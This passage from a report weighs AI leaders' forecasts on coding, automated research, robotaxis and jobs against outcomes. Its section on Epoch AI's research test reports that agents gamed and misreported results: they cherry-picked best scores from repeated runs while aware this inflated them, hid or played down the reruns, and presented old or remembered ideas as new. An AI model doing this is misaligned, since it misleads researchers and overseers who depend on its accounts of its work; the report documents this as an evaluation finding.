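If the forecast was only about Anthropic's merged code, it probably came true late. Redwood expected this to take 9 to 15 months, or 1.5 to 2.5 times as long as forecast, and the spokesperson's figure of 70–90% after ten months fits that estimate. The forecast might have come true on time only if it counted any useful code written at Anthropic, and Redwood doubts that most listeners understood it that way.

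Redwood also tried to score Amodei's forecast. Amodei gave no probability, so Redwood had to guess one. "Three to six months" suggests he thought success was most likely about four and a half months away, and Redwood took this to mean a 65% chance within six months. Redwood's author had predicted that it wouldn't happen, and calculated that this prediction would have beaten Amodei's by "a little over 1 bit" on a log score, which means it gave the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability.

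Amodei was still defending the forecast in early 2026, when he told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He had originally made the forecast about "the code", without naming particular companies. He also called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion".

### Why lines of code are a poor measure of engineering

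He was right about the criterion. If people write as many lines of code as before and AI writes ten times as many on top, AI's share is 10/11, or 91%, even though it has replaced no human work. If the total stays the same and AI takes over nine lines in every ten, its share is 90%. So you can't tell from the percentage whether AI is producing a lot of new software or replacing programmers.

Much of the extra code may also have little value. Redwood argued that AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of such code, which raises AI's share of the code but adds little to what a company gets done. Engineers at AI companies may also use the tools as much as possible to test them and learn how they work.

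Writing code is also only part of the job. If it takes 40% of an engineer's week and AI does nine-tenths of it instantly, the week's work takes 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64 of the time, so the engineer is about 1.6 times as fast. If checking the AI's code then takes another tenth of the original week, the gain falls to about 1.35 times. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a task you can't speed up limits the overall gain. The checking is a real burden, and Hale (2026), in *AI is helping coders save time*, reports that faster code production has made reviewers' jobs harder.

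Amodei's own estimate of the gain was smaller than the one in this example. In the interview with Patel, he estimated that coding models gave an overall speed-up of 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. Anthropic's spokesperson had recently said that AI wrote 70–90% of the company's code.

Patel was sceptical that the gain was even that large. He asked why the world wasn't seeing a "renaissance of software", and cited a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less so. Amodei replied that commercial pressure at Anthropic left no room for tools that only felt useful. His answer is about one company, and he has an interest in selling the tools. But the evidence has moved in his direction since then. Agents opened 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, which suggests people are now starting far more software projects and changes,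 whatever their quality.

Newer models also save more time than older ones, at least on one task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave people eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster. It randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from earlier in the year. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared only these two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people are with AI than without it.

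Amodei described to Patel a series of milestones that separates these ideas. First AI writes 90% of the lines of code, then all of them. Next it does 90% of engineering tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos, and then all of today's tasks. The last milestone is a 90% fall in demand for software engineers. He said people had confused the first milestone with the last. Most other leaders' forecasts about programming concern the later milestones.

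### Forecasts that AI would do an engineer's job

| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Companies such as Meta will probably have AI that works as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Apr 2025 | Eric Schmidt, formerly Google | AI replaces the vast majority of programmers within a year | Apr 2026 | Missed |
| Oct 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | An automated AI research intern | Sept 2026 | Came true, by OpenAI's own definition |
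| Oct 2025 | Altman | An automated AI researcher | Mar 2028 | Still open |
| Jan 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI may do most or all software engineering from start to finish in 6–12 months | Jan 2027 | Cannot be scored ("may") |
| Early 2026 | Amodei | AI does coding from start to finish in one or two years | Early 2028 | Still open |

Zuckerberg said on Joe Rogan's podcast that AI would probably be able to do the work of a mid-level engineer in 2025. It couldn't by the end of that year. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, puts that length at about 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by early 2026. Failing half of all six-hour tasks is well short of the work of a mid-level engineer, who can finish a project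 lasting days or weeks with occasional advice.

Supporters of the forecast could cite Cherny, who said Claude wrote all 22 pull requests he submitted in one day and all 27 from the day before, though he was still choosing and directing the work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of six models, including these two, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is a research organisation, so this is indirect evidence about software companies, but it suggests that even the newest models fall short of what Zuckerberg described. The lateness ratio is therefore already nearly 2.

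Schmidt's forecast that AI would replace most programmers was much bolder and failed more clearly. By April 2026, most programmers were instead using AI as a tool. In the JetBrains survey months later, 90% of developers said they worked with AI agents every week. Entry-level openings for software engineers have declined, but that is far from replacing most of the profession.

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI that handles most or all software engineering. Because he hedged, the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong. Without the hedge, the deadline would be January 2027, and the forecast would look unlikely to come true given how much human direction agents still need. In his interview with Patel a few weeks later, he gave a firmer forecast with a longer timeline, saying of end-to-end coding, "I think we'll be there in one or two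 years". He was almost certain it would happen within ten.

Cherny also forecast in January that most of the industry would see figures similar to Anthropic's "in the coming months". The phrase sets no deadline, but the JetBrains figure was still 47% about eight months later.

### OpenAI's research intern

Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI calls these targets goals, but they can be scored because they have dates, and the company has announced a result for the first. Hassabis said earlier in 2025 that an automated researcher was "a few years away", which is too vague to score.

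On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said that the company had met the intern target. It defines an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

*OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) already reported the "few days" task length in March. But OpenAI was then planning an "autonomous" intern, and the September definition has it working "under human direction", which is easier to achieve.

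OpenAI published several measurements to support its claim. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the tenth who used the most each used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI noted that its computing power had grown too.

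Most of this measures how much AI the researchers used. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. How often agents succeeded is more relevant. OpenAI used another AI system to judge this and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But a human had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get harder, so work that takes days probably needs even more.

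OpenAI also sorted its agents' work using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks, each rated by how far current models automate it. Every category grew in 2026, especially technical help and experiment monitoring. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what agents produced, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

This is roughly what an intern does, so the forecast came true by OpenAI's definition. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) notes that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and judged whether it had met the goal. No outside group has checked the result against the definition.

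### Epoch AI's test of automated research

Epoch AI has run an independent test of a harder task, inventing a new method without human help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. In the test, InnovationEval, an AI agent has to develop a new technique for post-training, the stage in which developers improve a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. The agent comes up with ideas, writes the code, runs experiments, interprets the results and tries again until it succeeds or gives up.

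Epoch compared the agents' results with a technique from a recent paper by human researchers, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave the agents a strong existing method as a starting point and measured how much of SDPO's improvement over that method they could match. Two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

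Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains from outside the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

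Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs and reported the best scores, so random variation made a useless method look better. The records show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model) and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left its reruns out altogether. Both write-ups also presented old ideas as new. A researcher would have to check all of the agents' work, which reduces the time the agents save.

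Anthropic and OpenAI released newer models before Epoch finished, and the SDPO paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. In a separate run, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still did worse than the original. So the models had trouble both finding a new idea and carrying out a known one.

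The test used only one human paper, and a different one might have given a different result. But AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion after agents worked on the main questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors judged the research and rejected both pieces.

All of this is consistent with OpenAI's claim about an intern, since interns work on tasks that someone else has defined. But it shows how much AI still lacks to be the researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028. That deadline is still 15 months away, and Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities needed for AI research were also becoming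 harder to measure. That will make it harder for outsiders to check whether OpenAI has met its target. Epoch plans to expand and repeat its test.

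## What happened to the forecasts about self-driving cars?

Tech leaders have been forecasting self-driving cars since the early 2010s, so most of their deadlines have passed. Nearly all the well-known forecasts were too early. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities, but nobody can yet buy a car that will drive them anywhere while they sleep, which Musk has been promising since 2014.

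Engineers grade driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2 the car steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road. A level 4 car needs no driver within a limited area or set of conditions, and a level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could. Full Self-Driving (FSD), the software Tesla sells to car owners, is level 2. Some cars in Tesla's taxi service, Robotaxi, drive unsupervised, but only inside fixed zones.

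### Musk's forecasts, year by year

For events that have not happened, the lateness ratio in this table is calculated as of 5 December 2026, and a plus sign marks it as a minimum.

| Date | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | Dec 2017 | Missed | 5.5+ |
| June 2016 | Complete autonomy in under two years, then at least a year for regulators | June 2018 for the technology | Missed | 5.3+ |
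| Apr 2017 | Drivers can sleep at the wheel in about two years | Apr 2019 | Missed | 4.8+ |
| Nov 2018 | Full self-driving next year, as a general solution | End of 2019 | Missed | 7.0+ |
| Apr 2019 | Tesla robotaxis next year, more than a million of them | End of 2020 | First driverless taxis came in Jan 2026; the million missed | 4.0 for the first taxis; 4.5+ for the million |
| July 2020 | Basic functions of level 5 complete this year | End of 2020 | Missed | 13.4+ |
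| Jan 2021 | The car drives more reliably than a person this year | End of 2021 | Missed | No agreed measure |
| Apr 2022 | Tesla's AI and cameras match or beat human drivers this year | End of 2022 | Missed | No agreed measure |
| July 2023 | Full self-driving at level "four or five" this year | End of 2023 | Level 4 came true late, in Jan 2026; level 5 missed | 5.2 for level 4; 7.0+ for level 5 |
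| Oct 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California next year | End of 2025 | Texas came true late; California missed | 1.05 for Texas; 1.8+ for California |
| Jan 2025 | Paid, unsupervised service in Austin in June | June 2025 | Came true late, in Jan 2026 | 2.4 |
| Apr 2025 | Millions of Teslas driving themselves in the second half of 2026 | End of 2026 | Still open | |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for probably half the US population by year's end | End of 2025 | Missed | 3.1+ |
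| Jan 2026 | Driverless Teslas in a quarter to half of the US by year's end | End of 2026 | Still open | |
| Dec 2026 | Unsupervised driving works everywhere on Earth next year | End of 2027 | Still open | |

None of these forecasts was too cautious. The two with deadlines at the end of this month will almost certainly prove wrong, since Tesla has about 1,300 taxis in eight cities.

Musk's earliest forecast of when people could sleep in a self-driving car has held up best. In October 2014 he gave 2023 as the date, and the wait so far has been only 1.3 times as long as he predicted. He then became more optimistic, saying it was about two years away in 2017, 14 months away in November 2018 and 13 months away in December 2026.

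The narrower forecasts came closer. In January 2025, Musk was still promising unsupervised driving in Texas that year, according to Hetzner (2025), *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*. Tesla opened its Austin taxi service on time in June 2025, but with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. The first cars without monitors came on 22 January 2026, three weeks after the end of the year. The whole Austin fleet did not seem to be running without them until August 2026, according to Bonk (2026), *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. If the Austin forecast meant the whole fleet, its ratio rises from 2.4 to 3.7.

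Musk is optimistic about most things Tesla does, but especially about self-driving. Hudson Labs has scored his public predictions about the company since 2019. He made 11 about self-driving and robotaxis between February 2019 and January 2022, and ten failed. The other correctly gave the release date of a test version that a driver had to supervise. Many of his forecasts about factories and products also missed, but Tesla often delivered within months or a couple of years of the predicted date. Its Berlin factory opened less than three months late, and the Cybertruck pickup was about two years late.

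The December 2026 forecast is unusual because Musk gave a probability, telling shareholders he was 99% confident (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). His Brier score will be 0.0001 if he is right and 0.98, almost the worst possible, if he is wrong. But he also said that availability would depend on regulators (trend, 2026, *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können*). He was therefore forecasting that the software will work, whether or not regulators allow people to use it. Nobody has defined a test for that, so Tesla could declare success by its own standard.

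Tesla's own plans are much more modest. In October its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. Owners would get it by adding their cars to Tesla's taxi fleet, so the cars would drive themselves only inside the taxi zones (Lambert 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). In July 2025 Musk had said "confidently" that owners could do this in 2026.

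Even the supervised version is behind Musk's schedule abroad. At Davos in January 2026, he expected approval in Europe and China by February. In December he was hoping for approval across the EU and in China that month, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026). Nine EU countries had approved it by then.

### Forecasts by other companies

Like Musk, executives at Google, Ford, General Motors (GM) and the ride-hailing company Lyft gave dates for self-driving cars that were too early.

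| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people can use self-driving cars within five years | Sept 2017 | Came true late, in Oct 2020 | 1.6 |
| Aug 2016 | Mark Fields, Ford | Cars without steering wheels in a ride service, in high volume | End of 2021 | Missed | 1.9+ |
| Sept 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides are in self-driving cars | End of 2021 | Missed | 1.9+ |
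| Sept 2016 | Zimmer | Private car ownership all but ends in major US cities | End of 2025 | Missed | 1.1+ |
| Nov 2017 | Dan Ammann, GM | Robotaxis at large scale in dense cities | End of 2019 | Missed | 4.3+ |

Keenable lists both of Zimmer's forecasts. His ratio of 1.1 for car ownership makes the forecast look better than it is, as ratios for long forecasts tend to do, because the event is still far from happening.

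Brin's forecast is the only one that came true. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. It had let invited families ride with a safety driver since April 2017, so Brin was on time if those rides count.

Ford and GM have given up on robotaxis. Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and GM stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024. The forecasts discussed here are famous, so they probably look worse than a random sample would. But companies with different technology and leaders were also too optimistic, so Musk's temperament can't fully explain the errors.

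### Where driverless services stand in late 2026

Waymo is far ahead in the United States. It reached 14 cities at the start of September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and added Las Vegas two weeks later. In October it began adding nearly 250 square miles across five of its areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). California's regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, or about 51,000 a day. Waymo drives nearly half of its miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

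Waymo also misses dates. It planned to start commercial service in London in September 2026 but still had no permit in the middle of that month, according to *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026). Amazon's Zoox has charged for driverless rides in Las Vegas since August. In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide had all started driverless services by 2025.

Tesla's taxis run without a supervisor in eight cities in Texas and Florida. In October, when they ran in six cities, most of the service zones were small, and the cars kept to low-speed routes and largely avoided highways. Tesla's San Francisco Bay Area service still has a safety driver in every car. The Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, carries passengers in Austin and Dallas and is due in Miami on 10 December.

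Tesla is growing quickly from a small base. Its unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 in late July to one million by 3 September (James (2026), *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On 2 December it announced 10 million autonomous miles, but it is unclear whether that includes supervised miles (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Waymo had passed 200 million by August, but it took ten years to reach its first 10 million, compared with about 18 months for Tesla. Tesla may therefore catch up faster than its record of forecasts suggests.

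### Why the forecasts missed

Most driving is easy, and software learned to do it quickly. The hard part is the huge number of unusual situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a mattress falling off a truck. Each is rare, but a car that drives all day will keep encountering new ones.

Musk acknowledged in 2017 that a car that worked 99.9% of the time would not be good enough to sleep in. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, or one every 50,000 trips if a typical trip is ten miles. A car that worked on 99.9% of trips and crashed on the rest would crash 50 times as often.

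A self-driving car can improve quickly and still be years from ready. If a car makes a dangerous mistake every 500 miles and has to reach one every 500,000, it needs a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings. If reliability doubles every six months, that takes about five years. During that time, the engineers see exponential improvement, and the car seems nearly finished to anyone who takes a short ride.

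Proving that the car is safe takes even longer. Tesla reports no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists in its unsupervised service from 22 January to 18 October 2026, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). The cars had driven two or three million miles by then. An average American driver would have one or two injury crashes over that distance, so the clean record is encouraging but could be luck. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 80 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatal crash rate was no higher than theirs.

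Driving mistakes can also do serious harm that can't be undone. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and GM closed the business about a year later. To avoid such accidents, companies keep a person in the car until errors are very rare. A car that can handle 99% of a trip still needs a driver for the whole trip, so it saves almost no labour.

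In a demonstration, the company chooses the route, the weather and the number of attempts. Musk promised that a Tesla would drive coast to coast without anyone touching the controls by the end of 2017. In February 2018 he promised the drive within "three months, six months at the outside", but Tesla missed both dates. A year later he said that Tesla could have gamed the demonstration and done the drive in 2018, according to CleanTechnica's *Honest Thinking*. In June 2025 he forecast that a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home by 28 June, and it did. The trip was about 15 miles, and Tesla then put the car back on the supervised software.

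A robotaxi service has to handle whatever trip a customer asks for. If 99.9% of Waymo's rides in California went perfectly, about 51 a day would still go wrong, and someone would have to deal with each one. Tesla's staff move stuck cars remotely, and the software to let owners do this isn't finished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Musk told shareholders it would be dangerous to give that ability to everyone on the internet, which is one reason he expects Tesla to keep most Cybercabs itself.

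Regulation explains little of Musk's forecasting record, though he often blames regulators for possible delays. It has affected where Tesla operates more than when its technology was ready. Texas and Florida have few restrictions on driverless cars, yet Tesla had no unsupervised taxis there until 2026. California is stricter. According to Lambert, Tesla keeps safety drivers there because it doesn't want to give the state the data required for more automated systems. Waymo accepts California's rules and carries more than a million passengers a month there.

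### What carries over to AI that works with text and code

Chatbots and coding agents can also do well in a demonstration without being dependable in everyday use. Long tasks make this problem worse because errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. As with self-driving cars, people also still need to supervise these systems. OpenAI's research agents, for example, need human help with many longer tasks.

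Errors in text and code usually do much less harm than driving errors, though. A programmer can test code before anyone uses it and restore the old version if it fails. An AI that writes text or code can save its user a lot of work even if it is right only 90% of the time, but a car with that error rate would still need a driver.

An AI can also retry some tasks. If it solves a problem on one attempt in five, and a test can recognise a correct answer, 20 independent attempts will produce at least one about 99% of the time. A mathematician needs only one correct proof and can discard the failures, so a successful demonstration already provides the needed result. A company can release a new model to all its users within days because it doesn't need a fleet of vehicles or a permit for each city.

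This probably explains why forecasts about AI-written code came closer to being right than those about cars. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code was close to true at Anthropic four months after its deadline. Musk forecast "complete autonomy" within two years, but eleven years later Tesla owners still have to watch the road.

The advantage disappears when AI acts on its own and nobody can easily reverse the result. An agent that sends payments, changes a hospital's records or controls a power grid has to handle rare cases correctly the first time, as a car does. Forecasts that AI will do such work unsupervised face the same obstacles as robotaxi forecasts, even though the AI works only through software.

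## Did jobs and the economy change as fast as predicted?

So far, jobs and the economy have changed much less than tech leaders forecast. AI improved quickly in 2025 and 2026, but the United States is short of radiologists, unemployment has not jumped, and only about one in six American employees uses AI at work every day. The deadlines for two of the four best-known forecasts about work have passed. The other two deadlines are August 2027 and May 2030.

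### The forecasts and their deadlines

| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto and Google | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021, or 2026 with his hedge | Missed |
| Jan 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Cannot be scored ("may") |
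| May 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | May 2030 | Cannot be scored ("could"); otherwise still open |
| Feb 2026 | Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Most office tasks "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months" | Aug 2027 | Still open |

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) paraphrased Amodei's forecast, so "could" may be the reporters' word. Later versions also dropped the qualifier "entry-level". For example, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026) says Amodei once claimed AI could eliminate 50% of white-collar jobs, a much bolder forecast than the original.

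Suleyman's forecast also changed in the retelling. In a Financial Times interview published on 11 February 2026, he said AI would fully automate most of the tasks done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes his exact words. ARY News' headline, *Microsoft AI chief predicts end of white-collar work in 18 months* (2026), presented this as the end of the jobs themselves. A lawyer who hands most tasks to software may still have a job, or may lose it well before the software can do everything.

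### Radiologists

Hinton was a professor in Toronto who also spent more than a decade at Google. At a machine learning conference in 2016, he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but "hasn't yet looked down", according to Fortune (2026). Many versions of his forecast, including the one in the AI Forecast Ledger, omit a hedge quoted in The New Republic: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." That ten-year period has now passed too.

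The economist Joshua Gans was in the room when Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists, and he remembers that nobody on stage disagreed. The advice assumed that hospitals would need fewer radiologists once software could read images better than they could.

That assumption failed, as Radiology Business reports in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The number of American radiologists has grown, and the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400. The average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, so students who took Hinton's advice gave up a well-paid career in a field with a shortage. O'Donnell and Jones (2026) add in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists. Hinton did not mention technologists, who operate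 the scanners, so their shortage is better evidence of demand for scans than of his accuracy.

The prediction about performance is harder to score. AI systems can now detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans to the front of the queue, and some draft a preliminary interpretation. In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton said he had predicted that radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore" in about five years. By that measure the forecast clearly missed, because radiologists still read the images.

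Hinton has admitted part of the error. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together, rather than AI replacing radiologists.

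### Agents in the workforce

Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections*, a blog post that also said OpenAI knew how to build AGI, that the first agents "may" "materially change the output of companies" that year. The word "may" makes the forecast impossible to score, although the AI Forecast Ledger marks it as missed. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, was firmer. He said that in 2025 ChatGPT would go from being very smart to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotels.

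Newport argues in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that none of this happened outside programming. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent once spent 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website. That is only one failure, but Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also said the industry had been making "overpredictions" and that this would be the decade of the agent, not the year.

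Programmers did start handing work to agents in 2025, so the forecast arguably came true at software companies. Overall use of AI also grew faster than expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI was assisting with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. That is still a small share, and in most of those tasks a person was using AI as a tool.

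Agents have improved a lot since Newport wrote in January 2026. For example, the best agent's success rate on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in nine months. If companies outside software are now getting much more done because of agents, Altman's prediction was about a year early, but the surveys of late 2026 don't show this yet.

### Entry-level jobs

If AI is starting to remove the jobs in Amodei's forecast, the effect should appear first among young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work. National unemployment figures could easily hide it.

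*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the clearest sign of such an effect. The Stanford study used records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It ranked occupations by their exposure to AI and tracked employment by age group, adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm at once. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

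Companies also cut back on young hires for other reasons in those years. Interest rates rose sharply, and technology firms had recruited too many people during the pandemic. Adjusting for firm-wide changes removes some of these effects, but not the effect of a firm deciding to stop hiring beginners specifically.

Even if AI caused the whole decline, it was far slower than Amodei's forecast requires. To halve in five years, a group of jobs has to shrink by about 13% every year. Employment among the study's young workers in the most exposed occupations fell 13% in a little over two and a half years.

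Other studies found almost no effect on workers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official employment records. Workers whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots had the same earnings and hours as others, and the data ruled out an average effect larger than 1%. But the surveys ended in 2024, before companies had useful AI agents.

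Rogelberg reports that the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, has found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations or in how long people from jobs highly exposed to AI stay unemployed. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Anthropic has an interest in calming the public, but McCrory's finding also undercuts a forecast by the company's chief executive.

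These results are compatible with the Stanford study, because workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations are a small part of the labour force.

Layoffs are weaker evidence. Technology companies had cut more than 115,000 jobs by late May 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025, and Meta, Amazon and Snap were among those citing AI as a reason. But a company that hired too many people has a reason to blame AI instead. The cuts are also small compared with the more than a million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

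### Use, profits and growth

*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, and 16% used it daily. Four years after ChatGPT's release, nearly half rarely or never used AI at work.

Most companies do not report making more money from AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey from August, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. That figure includes even small effects, and the companies were judging their own results.

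AI's effect on national output is also small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Most of the money goes on imports, which don't count towards GDP. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large", so AI has raised GDP mostly because companies are spending to build it.

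A rough calculation shows why the productivity gain would be hard to see. If AI helps with 5.7% of tasks and saves a quarter of the time on each, total working time falls by 0.057 × 0.25, or about 1.4%. This raises output only if people use the saved time to produce more. In 2025 Amodei told Axios that a future in which the economy grows 10% a year and 20% of people have no job was "very possible". He gave no date, and the economy of 2026 is far from that.

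Todd points out that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, so the executives' wrong forecasts about jobs don't show that the economy was unusually hard to predict. AI companies' revenue, however, grew faster than forecasters expected.

### Altman's concessions

Altman has twice admitted in 2026 that he was wrong about the economy. In May he told Matt Comyn, the head of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. He said he was "delighted" to be wrong and that "my intuitions were just off", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on AI ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ Predictions*.

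Altman made a broader concession in August. The podcaster David Senra asked him about a forecast by Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the shopping software company Shopify, that 2026 would be the year every business was up for grabs. Altman disagreed. He had expected disruption soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, but people kept buying from the same companies and using the same tools. "The economy just has so much inertia," he said, and "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". He also said changing behaviour was "much harder than the tech nerds realize".

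The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* notes that Altman did not say which of OpenAI's forecasts he now considers wrong or give the new timelines. He conceded only that people adopt AI slowly. In the same interview, he said that the technical pieces were all in place, the lack of an "iPhone moment" was "mostly a product failure", and models were about to overtake the smartest people.

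Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time Before AI* calls the concession "a camouflaged sales pitch" because a slow transition sounds less frightening. Altman had a reason to sound reassuring, since OpenAI had filed confidentially in June to go public. But the data confirm the error he admitted, and most of the people in this record have never admitted an error.

### Why better AI changes the economy slowly

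Even Altman, the head of OpenAI, has been slow to adopt AI for some tasks. In May he said he had tried letting AI answer his email and messages, then gone back to writing them himself because he cared about dealing with people. In August he said he still copied text between apps by hand, though he knew Codex, OpenAI's agent, could do it for him. An insurance clerk with ten-year-old software and no say in buying new tools will probably change more slowly.

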